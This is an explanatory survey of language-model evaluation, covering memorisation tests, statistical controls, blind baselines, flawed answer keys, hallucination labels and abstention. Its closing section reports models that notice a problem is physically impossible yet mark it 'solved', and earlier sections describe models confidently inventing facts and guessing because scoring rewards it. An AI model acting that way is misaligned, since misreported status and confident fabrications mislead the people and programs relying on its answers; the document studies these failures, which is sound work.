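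The question about the sister's brothers is close to a minimal pair with the original. Swapping "sisters" and "brother" changes the right answer from M + 1 to the number of brothers given in the text, so a model that merely repeats a number can answer this question correctly but not the original. Repeating a number also fails on the question about girls, because its answer is M + 1 too. Models that answered it correctly could count Alice among the girls, but often failed to count her among her brother's sisters.

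These swings show that the models didn't apply one method to all four versions. They aren't evidence that the models had memorised the problem, because a model that had stored the problem's template should do well on every version.

Evidence about memorisation comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared a month after the researchers published the problem. It solved nearly every version, even with Bob in place of Alice. But it did badly on a related, still unpublished problem in which Alice and Bob are sister and brother, and the text says how many sisters she has and how many brothers he has. To test whether having the original problem in the training data could produce this pattern, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of it. The model's score rose from about zero to nearly perfect on most versions, including those with Bob, but stayed poor on the related problem.

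So changing the names and numbers may not remove the effect of a leaked template. It is less certain that a leaked template explains Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), the study's earlier version, reports that Claude 3 Opus, which was already available when the original problem came out, also did much worse on the related problem than on the original. The related problem may simply be harder for these models.

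Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer, did better, but their accuracy still varied widely. Because the original problem might have leaked into their training data, the researchers also tested them on other versions. In one, Alice has 3 male and 6 female friends, she and her friends are all friends with each other and with nobody else, and the question is how many female friends one of the men has.

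| Model | AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | MATH-500, competition-style problems | Alice's friends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s1.1-32B | 65% | 89% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 97% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Llama 70B | 70% | 95% | 54% |
| o1-mini | 64% | 90% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Qwen 32B | 73% | 94% | 0.3% |

The last score is too low for guessing, since picking a number from one to ten at random would give the right answer about one time in ten. The model must therefore have gone wrong in much the same way nearly every time. o3-mini and o1-preview averaged above 70% across three such problems, with only small fluctuations, though nobody outside OpenAI can check whether similar problems were in their training data.

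All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The problems also closely resemble one that the researchers published because models failed it. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that the variations lack diversity, and the results don't show how often models fail simple problems in general.

### When a lower score is not evidence of memorisation

Testers often infer memorisation from a drop in score. Spelled out, the argument runs:

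1. A model does well on a set of published questions.
2. It does worse on variations that are just as hard.
3. Only stored text about the originals could make them easier for the model.
4. So the model had memorised the originals, at least in part.

In GSM-Symbolic, an influential 2024 study, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school arithmetic problems and wrote 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers. Scores fell across 25 models, which the researchers took as a sign that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

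Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight, partly because 100 originals give an imprecise baseline. A model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 4 points on 100 questions, so a drop of a few points could be chance. The 50 variants of a problem also share its difficulty, so they don't count as 50 independent questions.

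The second premise was false as well, because the variants tended to contain larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues measured a problem's load of digits, D, by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. For a problem with the numbers 12 and 350, D is 1.08 + 2.54 = 3.62. They then fitted, for each model,

log(p / (1 − p)) = aᵢ + bV + cD

Here p is the chance of a right answer, aᵢ is how easy problem i is to begin with, and V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. If b is still clearly negative once the formula includes D, larger numbers don't explain the drop. For four of the eight models, including D made the drop insignificant.

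The drop in score clearly had several causes across the models. For phi-2, it disappeared when the model wrote a short program and let the computer do the arithmetic, which suggests weak arithmetic. For gemma-2b, it disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt began by listing which quantity belonged to what, which suggests weak binding. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training. These were all small, older models, and a drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real.

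Testing a model on variations of questions it got right can produce a drop in score even if the model memorised nothing. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly. A tester asks it 100 questions, keeps the 80 or so it got right, and writes a variation of each. The score will fall from 100% to about 80%, because some of the right answers were luck. If the tester instead repeats the questions the model got wrong, the score will rise from 0% to about 80%.

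*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered competition problems in 13 ways, including distortions of the text. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%. Most of Claude's drop came from refusals to answer, so the size of the drop doesn't show that it had memorised the originals. The small losses don't rule out memorisation, because a distorted problem has the same answer as the original, and a model that deciphers it could recall that answer.

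*GSM-SEM* (2026) found that all 14 models it tested, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did significantly worse on school problems when the problems' meaning was changed. Such changes can make a problem harder, so this drop is weaker evidence of memorisation than a drop after changing only names would be. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added irrelevant text to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, and the performance of only one of its models, gpt-4o-mini, collapsed.

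Each rival explanation has its own control:

| Other reason for a drop | Control |
| --- | --- |
| The variations are harder | Compare with a model that trained before the originals came out |
| The text is longer | Add harmless text to the originals until the lengths match |
| The tester selected items by their results | Choose items in advance and run the originals again |
| Chance | Use many different problems, and group the variants of each |
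| Refusals or the wrong format | Read the answers and count these cases separately |

The first control is especially useful. If a model that may have seen the originals drops by 15 points and one that can't have seen them drops by 12, exposure probably accounts for at most about 3 points of the first model's drop.

### Altered rules and disguised games

A tester can also ask the same question under a different rule. In base 7, for example, each column is worth seven times the one to its right, so 25 + 36 makes 64. A system that repeats memorised base-10 sums will answer 61, so the tester can tell from the answer what went wrong.

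*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) applied this idea to several tasks. GPT-4 and other models of the time did much worse under altered rules, though mostly better than chance. The researchers also asked simple questions to check whether a model had understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly but still did worse on the task.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared base 10 and base 7 arithmetic in eight more recent open reasoning models, with numbers of up to ten digits and 32 tries at each problem. Every model solved every base 10 addition at least once. On average, 40% of the base 7 multiplications remained unsolved after all 32 tries. Comparing these two results overstates the effect of the base, because the operation differs too.

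The results for base 7 addition are more informative. The smallest model solved only 8% of three-digit additions on its first try but 98% within 32 tries. There are nearly 600 possible sums, so 32 random guesses would include the right one only about one time in twenty. The model could evidently do base 7 addition, but not reliably.

A model that correctly adds ten-digit numbers in base 10 can't be recalling stored sums, since there are more than 10¹⁹ pairs of such numbers. If it does worse in base 7, that shows it has had more practice in base 10. People are also slower in base 7, even though they haven't memorised every sum in base 10.

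Games allow a similar test. Suppose two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe in disguise, because the numbers fit into a square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested models on disguised versions of tic-tac-toe, and most played about as well as they did without the disguise. They often recognised the game under light disguises, but much less often under heavy ones. A model that recognises the game can use memorised positions, so steady play under heavy disguises is better evidence that a model worked from the rules.

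Invented words, such as the "pothlard" in Drożdż and Heilbron's stories, disguise objects in the same way.

### Withholding the key information

The blind baseline for questions about pictures is to ask them without the picture. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models answered 40% to 69% of one set of questions correctly with the picture and 5% to 9% without it, so nearly all of their success depended on the picture. The study uses this control because a lower score on newly worded questions could just mean that they were harder.

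The baseline is sometimes very high. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B scored 100% on a multiple-choice question about volume without seeing the picture. The answer options had a fixed layout, so the model could rely on their position. A test that always included the pictures would not have revealed this, nor would one that gave each model a single overall score.

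A baseline has to be compared with guessing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) put 4,751 questions to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the pictures. For 46% of the questions, at least one model was right. Guessing could produce a similar figure, because 536 of the questions were yes-or-no and 2,280 were multiple choice. If each multiple-choice question had four options (the real number ranged from two to ten), at least one of five independent guessers would be right on about 48% of all the questions. The 46% figure is therefore no evidence that the models could work out the answers from the words alone.

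A model's answers can show how it got its score. Without pictures, LLaVA's accuracy on 300 yes-or-no questions in *Seeing without Looking* (2026) fell from 94% to 50%. It had answered "no" every time, which was right for half the questions, rather than guessing at random. In *CordisBench* (2026), a test about software components that depend on each other, one model listed every option on some tasks. Its scores on those tasks stayed level as they got harder, which looked like steady partial reasoning.

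*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish test, has a second baseline that removes the question but keeps the picture and the answer options. The equivalent for the boxes is to delete the operations and ask about the final state. If a system still gets a question right, that question can't show that it followed the operations. Penalising wrong answers can discourage guessing, but a baseline is still needed to measure how well guessing scores.

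### Wrong reasons and wrong answer keys

All these tests rely on the assumption that right answers indicate competence and wrong ones indicate failure. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, checked this assumption for physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote numbered solutions to 79 questions. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those contained a false step.

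Most of these mistakes did no harm, because the model corrected them, they concerned a side remark, or the answer didn't depend on them. The argument for the right answer failed in only two solutions. One question was whether a certain resonance of a violin moves up or down when the player adds a mute. The model answered "down" on the grounds that the sound gets weaker, but the frequency actually falls because the mute adds mass. The other question was how many quantities of a certain kind lie below 14. The model wrongly took two of them to be equal, but the count was still right because they are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14.

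Two cases in 154 suggest that strong models seldom reach right answers to such questions by luck. Weak models do so more often. Nezhurina and colleagues found right answers to the family problem in which several mistakes cancelled out, and counted them as wrong.

The answer key can also be flawed. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 of the exam's physics questions and judged that the reference answers to 16 were incorrect or made no physical sense. Some other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, one metal fatigue calculation depended on the maximum number of load cycles. Both 10⁶ and 10⁷ are standard choices, but the key accepted only 10⁷.

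*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit, in which physicists reviewed 98 of the exam's physics questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The review found that 86 of the questions were defective, that the grader had marked the model's correct answers to four as wrong, and that the model had got the other eight wrong. Removing the defective questions raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

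The rise needs careful interpretation because the physicists examined only failures. Removing 86 failed questions from a list of 202 would by itself raise a score of 47.3% to about 82%. The reviewers had a reason for each removal, so many of the failures were not the model's fault. But they didn't look for faults in the 104 questions that the model had passed at least once, and some of those passes may be undeserved. The review of 99 questions is a better guide to the share of bad reference answers, since its questions weren't chosen by whether a model had failed them.

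Errors in an answer key can help expose memorisation. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, and no common mistake would lead to that answer, the model has probably seen the key. *HLE-Verified* (2026) provides a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, which would make such matches easier to find.

### A small test set for the boxes

The following three items distinguish a system that tracks the boxes from several that don't. The boxes are numbered 0 to 6, and the system may also answer "no box".

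1. Box 0 holds a key and a cup, and Box 2 holds a key. Remove the key from Box 2. Move the contents of Box 0 to Box 4. Which box has a key in it?
2. Box 3 holds a pill, and Box 5 holds a pill. Remove the pill from Box 5. Which box has a pill in it?
3. Box 1 holds a hat, and Box 5 holds a cup. Remove the hat from Box 1. Put the hat into Box 6. Move the contents of Box 6 to Box 2. Which box has a hat in it?

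| Method | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Passes all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Track the state | Box 4 | Box 3 | Box 2 | Always |
| Name the last box mentioned with the object | Box 2 | Box 5 | Box 6 | Never |
| Treat a removed object as gone from every box | No box | No box | No box | Never |
| Name the last box in the text | Box 4 | Box 5 | Box 2 | Never |
| Guess among the seven boxes | Right 1 time in 7 | Right 1 time in 7 | Right 1 time in 7 | 1 time in 343 |

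The second and third items build on two of the puzzle types that Tang and colleagues designed to expose the removal mark. The first and third also move an object without naming it, so a system that looks for the last sentence naming the object fails on them.

The guesser's chance of passing is (1/7)³, or about 0.3%. If a tester tries 100 guessing systems, the chance that at least one passes is about 25%. A better guesser would choose only among the boxes that each item mentions. There are three in the first item, two in the second and four in the third, so it would pass one time in 24, or about 4%.

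Minimal pairs make the set stricter. Changing one number in each item gives it a partner with a different answer:

| Item | Change | New answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Remove the key from Box 0 instead of Box 2 | Box 2 |
| 2 | Remove the pill from Box 3 instead of Box 5 | Box 5 |
| 3 | Move the contents of Box 5 instead of Box 6 | Box 6 |

A system has to get both items in a pair right. The cleverer guesser now passes all six items once in 576 tries, or about 0.2% of the time. A system can still get the new third item right by naming the last box mentioned with the hat, so the partners can't replace the originals.

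A system that passes has followed removals, returns and unnamed moves in short texts. It may have kept a running record of the boxes or gathered the facts only when asked, since both methods give the same answers. Testing longer chains of moves requires separate items. Once the set is published, models may train on it, and changing the objects and box numbers will guard only against recall of the exact items. To guard against a learned template, the tester also has to reserve some kinds of move for unpublished items.

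## Confident errors and how to diagnose them

A confident error is a wrong answer given with no sign of doubt. For example, CodeLlama-13B makes a confident error if it answers that Box 3 holds only the jar when the box also holds a pill. "Probably just the jar" would also be wrong, but it would give the reader a reason to check. "I can't tell what is in Box 3" would be an abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting ignorance.

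Some researchers judge confidence by wording, counting any answer without a hedge as confident, while others use the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. These measures can give different results, because a model can word an answer firmly even when it gave that answer a probability of only 30%.

Researchers often call confident errors "hallucinations", but they often use the word for other failures too. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so.

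### Asking again in different words

Kim and colleagues propose a re-elicitation test for sorting errors. After a wrong answer, the tester asks the same question in about ten other wordings that add no hints. If the model answers correctly for any of them, it had access to the right answer all along.

Let c₀ be the original prompt and V a set of variants, which can include rewordings, different instructions and different settings for picking tokens at random. If the response to c₀ is wrong or expresses doubt, the question gets one of three labels, based on the responses to c₀ and to everything in V:

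| Label | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Semantic illusion | correct(c) = 1 for at least one c |
| Expressed uncertainty | correct(c) = 0 for every c, and doubt(c) = 1 for at least one c |
| Confabulation | correct(c) = 0 and doubt(c) = 0 for every c |

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in their memory. "Semantic illusion" comes from a psychology experiment that asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", even though they knew it was Noah.

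The same question can show how the test works. Suppose three models all answer "two", and a tester then tries ten rewordings:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original question | Two | Two | Two |
| How many of each animal did Moses bring aboard the ark? | Two | Two | Two |
| Moses took how many animals of every kind onto the ark? | None, that was Noah | Two | I'm not sure |
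| Eight more rewordings | Two | Two | Two |
| Label | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |

The tester can't ask "Who took the animals onto the ark?", because that is a different question. If Model B would have answered "Noah", it had the fact it needed, but its error still counts as a confabulation under the test. The same could happen with GPT-4, which could name Tom Cruise's mother but not her son. The label therefore shows only that rewording didn't retrieve the answer, not that the model lacks the knowledge.

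### How far to trust the labels

Kim and colleagues tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using trivia questions that the models had to answer from memory. They started with 30 rewordings of each question, but labels based on about ten agreed with those from all 30 at a kappa of about 0.8. The labels were also fairly stable when the researchers changed how the model picks tokens. Llama's responses were word for word the same only 34% of the time, but its labels matched 85% of the time.

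The labels still depend on which variants the tester tried. Trying another rewording can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse, because a right answer already found still counts. The researchers therefore treat the rate of confabulation as an upper limit on the share of questions the model can't answer correctly under any wording.

Luck can have the opposite effect. On questions labelled semantic illusions, the median share of right answers was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, so the label often rests on a few successes. A model that picks at random among four plausible answers has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries, compared with 3% for a birthday, which has 365 possible answers. Requiring two or three right answers would make the label more trustworthy for questions with few plausible answers.

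The labels also describe a question across all its variants, not the one answer a user received. Model C's original answer was a confident error, but its question doesn't count as a hallucination because the model answered "I'm not sure" to one variant. If a model first answers "I don't know" and then gets one rewording right, the question counts as a semantic illusion, even though the first answer wasn't confident.

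Kim and colleagues suggest that fixing confabulations probably requires outside knowledge or retraining. These remedies suit questions a model answers from memory better than questions about a text. If CodeLlama-13B leaves out the pill in Box 3 however the tester words the question, its error is a confabulation by their definition, but the puzzle already contains every fact the model needs.

### What existing detectors catch

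The researchers then re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original questions, not the rewordings or the labels. When every instruction was just to answer the question, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding one instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" reduced confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%. Most of the confabulations were therefore on questions where the model would express uncertainty at least once if invited to.

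Seven of the methods rely on signs of uncertainty:

| Result | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors missed, no invitation | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, with invitation | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected, no invitation | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, with invitation | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

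These methods are best at flagging cases where the model itself expresses doubt, which is when a reader least needs a detector. They miss half of the confabulations that remain after the invitation, though that figure is rough because there are few such cases and the methods differed widely.

Methods that estimate uncertainty from a model's activations detected confabulations better than those that estimate it from the wording, since a confabulation contains no verbal sign of doubt. Only methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of confabulations, about 20%. Semantic illusions were easier to correct, which is less surprising because an error counts as a semantic illusion only if the model can produce the right answer.

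### Why training produces false facts

Some errors come from facts that a model had little chance to learn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that ordinary training makes such errors likely:

1. A base model learns to imitate its training text. Assume, generously, that everything in this text is true.
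2. Anyone can use such a model to judge statements, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above some threshold.
3. If these judgements are often wrong, the model must also generate false statements.
4. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so nobody can judge statements about them without having seen the facts.
5. The model will therefore generate false statements about facts of this kind, even though its training text contained none.

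The third step is a theorem. For questions with a limited set of possible answers,

error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of generated answers that are false. The misjudgement rate is the share of answers the model misjudges in a test where half the answers are valid and half are randomly chosen errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false answers to each question (the general version uses the largest |V| and the smallest |E|). For a birthday, there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. If the model misjudges 10% of the answers in the test, at least 20% − 0.5% − δ of the answers it generates must be false.

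The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things occur in the training text. The term compares how often the model's own answers have probabilities above the threshold with how often the real ones do. Training to imitate text tends to make δ small, because if it were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve the imitation.

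The researchers also estimate how many errors to expect on facts without a pattern. Their method resembles a birdwatcher's estimate of how many species are still missing from a log. If a fifth of the sightings are of species seen only once, there is roughly a one in five chance that the next bird will be new. In the same way, facts that appear only once in the training text suggest how many others don't appear at all. With a probability of at least 99%,

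error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them whose question has an answer in only one example. Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That is nearly right for large amounts of text. With 100 million examples, the formula guarantees 18% minus δ, but with one million, it guarantees only about 7.7% minus δ.

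Not every system has to make these errors. A program with a database and a calculator could answer what it can look up or work out, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never invent a birthday, but it would imitate ordinary text poorly, so its δ would be large. The researchers conclude that such errors are unavoidable only for base models.

### Why guessing pays

Developers could teach base models to abstain during the further training they do before release. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. A right-or-wrong test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

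Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but a penalty of 2 would make it worth answering at any confidence above two thirds.)

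Suppose two models each know 60 answers out of 100 and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others:

| Model | Right-or-wrong score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstains on the other 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guesses on the other 40 | 70 | 60 + 10 − 90 = −20 |

This scheme has several limitations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it treats all errors alike, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as a wholly invented one. It also does not account for partly informative answers such as "sometime in autumn". More seriously, it works only if the model can estimate well how likely it is to be right. A model that is wrongly 95% sure will answer despite the penalty, at least until further training with the penalty corrects its estimate.

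The argument about rare facts also leaves many errors unexplained. Rewording recovered the right answer for 62% of the errors in the trivia experiment, though some of these recoveries may have been luck. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested had stored nearly all the facts but often failed to recall them.

The argument about grading shows what a model would do if training maximised its test scores, but not that real models guess for this reason. They may also guess because the people who rate answers during training prefer assertive ones. A more direct test would be to train the same model under both scoring rules and compare how often it abstains.

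### When a familiar name suppresses "I don't know"

Whether a model answers could also depend on how familiar a name is. In 2025, Ferrando and colleagues found patterns in the activations of a Gemma 2 model that indicate whether it recognises an entity, and changing them altered how often it declined to answer. Such a mechanism can go wrong when a name is familiar but the model has few facts about the entity, because the familiarity suppresses "I don't know" and the model invents the missing facts.

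Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, looked for signs of familiarity in twelve models from four families. The models were tested on 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, ranging from obscure to famous, and 240 invented ones. A typical question was "Who is" followed by the name, and the probes read the activations at the question's last token, before the model began to answer.

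In the largest model of each family, the probes scored 0.86 to 0.93 at telling real names from invented ones. This score, called AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen real name gets a higher familiarity value than a randomly chosen invented one, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier given only the letters of the names scored 0.79. Spelling could therefore account for much of the result, but not all of it.

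For models trained specifically on Polish, familiarity also rose with the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page. The average correlation was 0.28 to 0.57 for most of these models, but at most 0.11 for the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. This suggests that familiarity reflects how much text about an entity the model was trained on.

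Brzezinka then changed the signal in Gemma-4-12B, the only one of the four largest models that ever declined to answer. The experiment used 126 athletes, split equally between well-known, obscure and invented ones. Shifting the activations towards "familiar" cut refusals on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up fluent biographies for them. Shifting them towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Random changes of the same size never produced a refusal in Polish and often turned the output into nonsense.

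This is strong evidence that the direction can control refusals, but weaker evidence that the model normally uses it that way. Brzezinka made the change at every token, including those in the answer, and tested it on the same athletes used to find the direction.

The other three models gave 1,600 answers each and never refused. Their activations also distinguished real names from invented ones, but this information didn't lead them to abstain. Gemma declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people but only 3% of the time for cities, so its training had apparently made it more likely to refuse biographical questions in particular.

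Asking a model whether it recognises a name is a poor way to test whether it can state facts about the person or thing named. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) compared models' self-reported recognition with their ability to state a specific fact. Self-reports from three companies' models correlated with each other at about 0.90, more closely than any of them correlated with that ability. The self-reports seem to reflect how famous a name is in the text that all the models were trained on.

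### A late and weak signal to abstain

Some questions are impossible for a model to answer even when it knows the subject well. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters handle three kinds of these questions: those with no definitive answer, those about a passage that lacks the answer, and those that require several documents when one is missing.

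Before a model picks a token, it computes a raw score for every possible token. The researchers compared the best score for a token that begins an answer with the best score for one that begins an abstention:

Δ = (highest score for beginning an answer) − (highest score for beginning an abstention)

If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ also tended to be lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had information about which questions they couldn't answer. Even so, Δ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

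To find the cause, Nguyen and colleagues adjusted the strength of each attention head and feed-forward block, and identified the small set of components that matters most for the decision to answer or abstain, 5.2% of the total in the median model. Components that favour answering mostly act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining tend to act later and are often too weak to reverse the lean towards answering.

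Strengthening the parts of the models that favour abstaining reduced the share of unanswerable questions they answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of questions they could have answered but didn't from 32.0% to 41.5%. Since the unmodified models already made both errors often, their problem was telling the two kinds of question apart, not simply answering too often.

The labels for the parts are also too simple. Removing the parts labelled as favouring answering made the models answer more often, apparently because these parts also help to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

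The separate contributions of these parts contain more information than their sum. A small network trained on the contributions made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more than a decision based on Δ, and cut needless abstentions to 12.7%. On two sets of questions not used in training, the average gain was 6.9 points. These results concern unanswerable questions, so they don't explain why a model gives a wrong answer to an answerable one.

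### How further training makes errors more confident

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They asked each one 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. (They used the geometric mean, so two tokens with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.96 give 0.97.)

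The last two columns, calculated from their counts, give the share of all confident answers that were wrong:

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Share wrong, base | Share wrong, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
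| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, partly because the tuned models were confident more often, including when they were right. The chance that a confident answer is wrong rose by a factor of about three to ten, which makes confidence a much less reliable way to decide which answers to check.

The tuned models normally receive questions in a chat format, so Huang and colleagues also gave three of them the same plain prompts as the base models. The tuned models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as their base versions. The researchers conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the effect, but their counts don't support this, because removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. Both the weights and the format contribute to the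 errors, and ordinary users usually use tuned models in the chat format.

These errors are hard to catch by asking again. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question, 68.4% of the confident errors came back as the same wrong answer, so a consistency check would have missed them. Of five methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, none removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors. Instructing a model to express uncertainty removed 5.6%, but the model also lost more than a third of its right answers.

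A proposed cause of these confident errors is a common form of training that shows a model pairs of answers and rewards it for favouring the preferred one. This training keeps widening the gap between the two even when the model has no knowledge to justify it. Limiting the gap reduced confident errors in Mistral-7B by 35.3% after eight passes through the data, compared with ordinary training of the same length. After a single pass, it reduced them by only 2.4%, so the limit mainly prevents damage from prolonged training.

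### Questions with a missing piece

A model can also make a confident error because the question is incomplete. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete and an incomplete version. One question was about Geronimo's tribe, and its incomplete version was "Of which tribe was this chief?" The sensible response to the incomplete version is to ask which chief is meant.

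The models asked for clarification or declined on only 33.7% of the incomplete questions, with little difference between models. When they answered, the error rate rose from 39.1% on the complete questions to 52.0% on the incomplete ones. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed.

Hedging was barely better than guessing at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. Across both versions of the questions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. The models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

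When the questions were incomplete, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 38.5% to 34.5%, while the share answered correctly fell from 59.9% to 31.8%. Oddly, 48% of the attempted answers were right even though the questions didn't identify their subjects. Some shortened questions still contained strong clues, and since many came from public tests, a model might have recognised the original. Sadi and colleagues also told the models to answer "accurately and concisely" and switched off or minimised their reasoning, which may have discouraged requests for clarification.

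### Reporting an impossible problem as solved

A model sometimes identifies what is wrong with a question and still reports an answer as if nothing were wrong. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It as Solved*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem was valid and the other had one value or assumption changed that made it physically impossible. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn that a problem might be flawed.

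In one problem, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The loads must lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version includes a gauge reading that puts that end 2.84 mm lower. Four models dealt with the contradiction differently:

| Model | What it did with the gauge reading | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6-Astra | Pointed out the contradiction and gave no numbers | Cannot solve |
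| Fable 5.1 | Pointed out the contradiction, set the reading aside and calculated the rest | Solved |
| Sonnet 5 | Took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down | Solved |
| Haiku 4.5 | Based its calculation on the reading | Solved |

Only GPT-6-Astra's reply counts as a rejection. It rejected all 30 flawed problems, as did Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 then answered a corrected version of the problem. Other AI models classified these replies, though Yang and Wang also checked the numbers separately.

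Whether these 11 replies are confident errors depends on how they are used. An engineer who reads the whole reply will see the warning, but a program that reads only the status will treat the problem as solved. In five cases, the correction appeared only in the running text, not in the field for the model's reasons. The choice of statuses was also awkward, since "cannot solve" poorly describes a problem that the model has just repaired and solved.

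In a later test of four models, the researchers replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason:

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, "cannot solve" | Flawed problems rejected, "flawed" | Valid problems solved, "cannot solve" | Valid problems solved, "flawed" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
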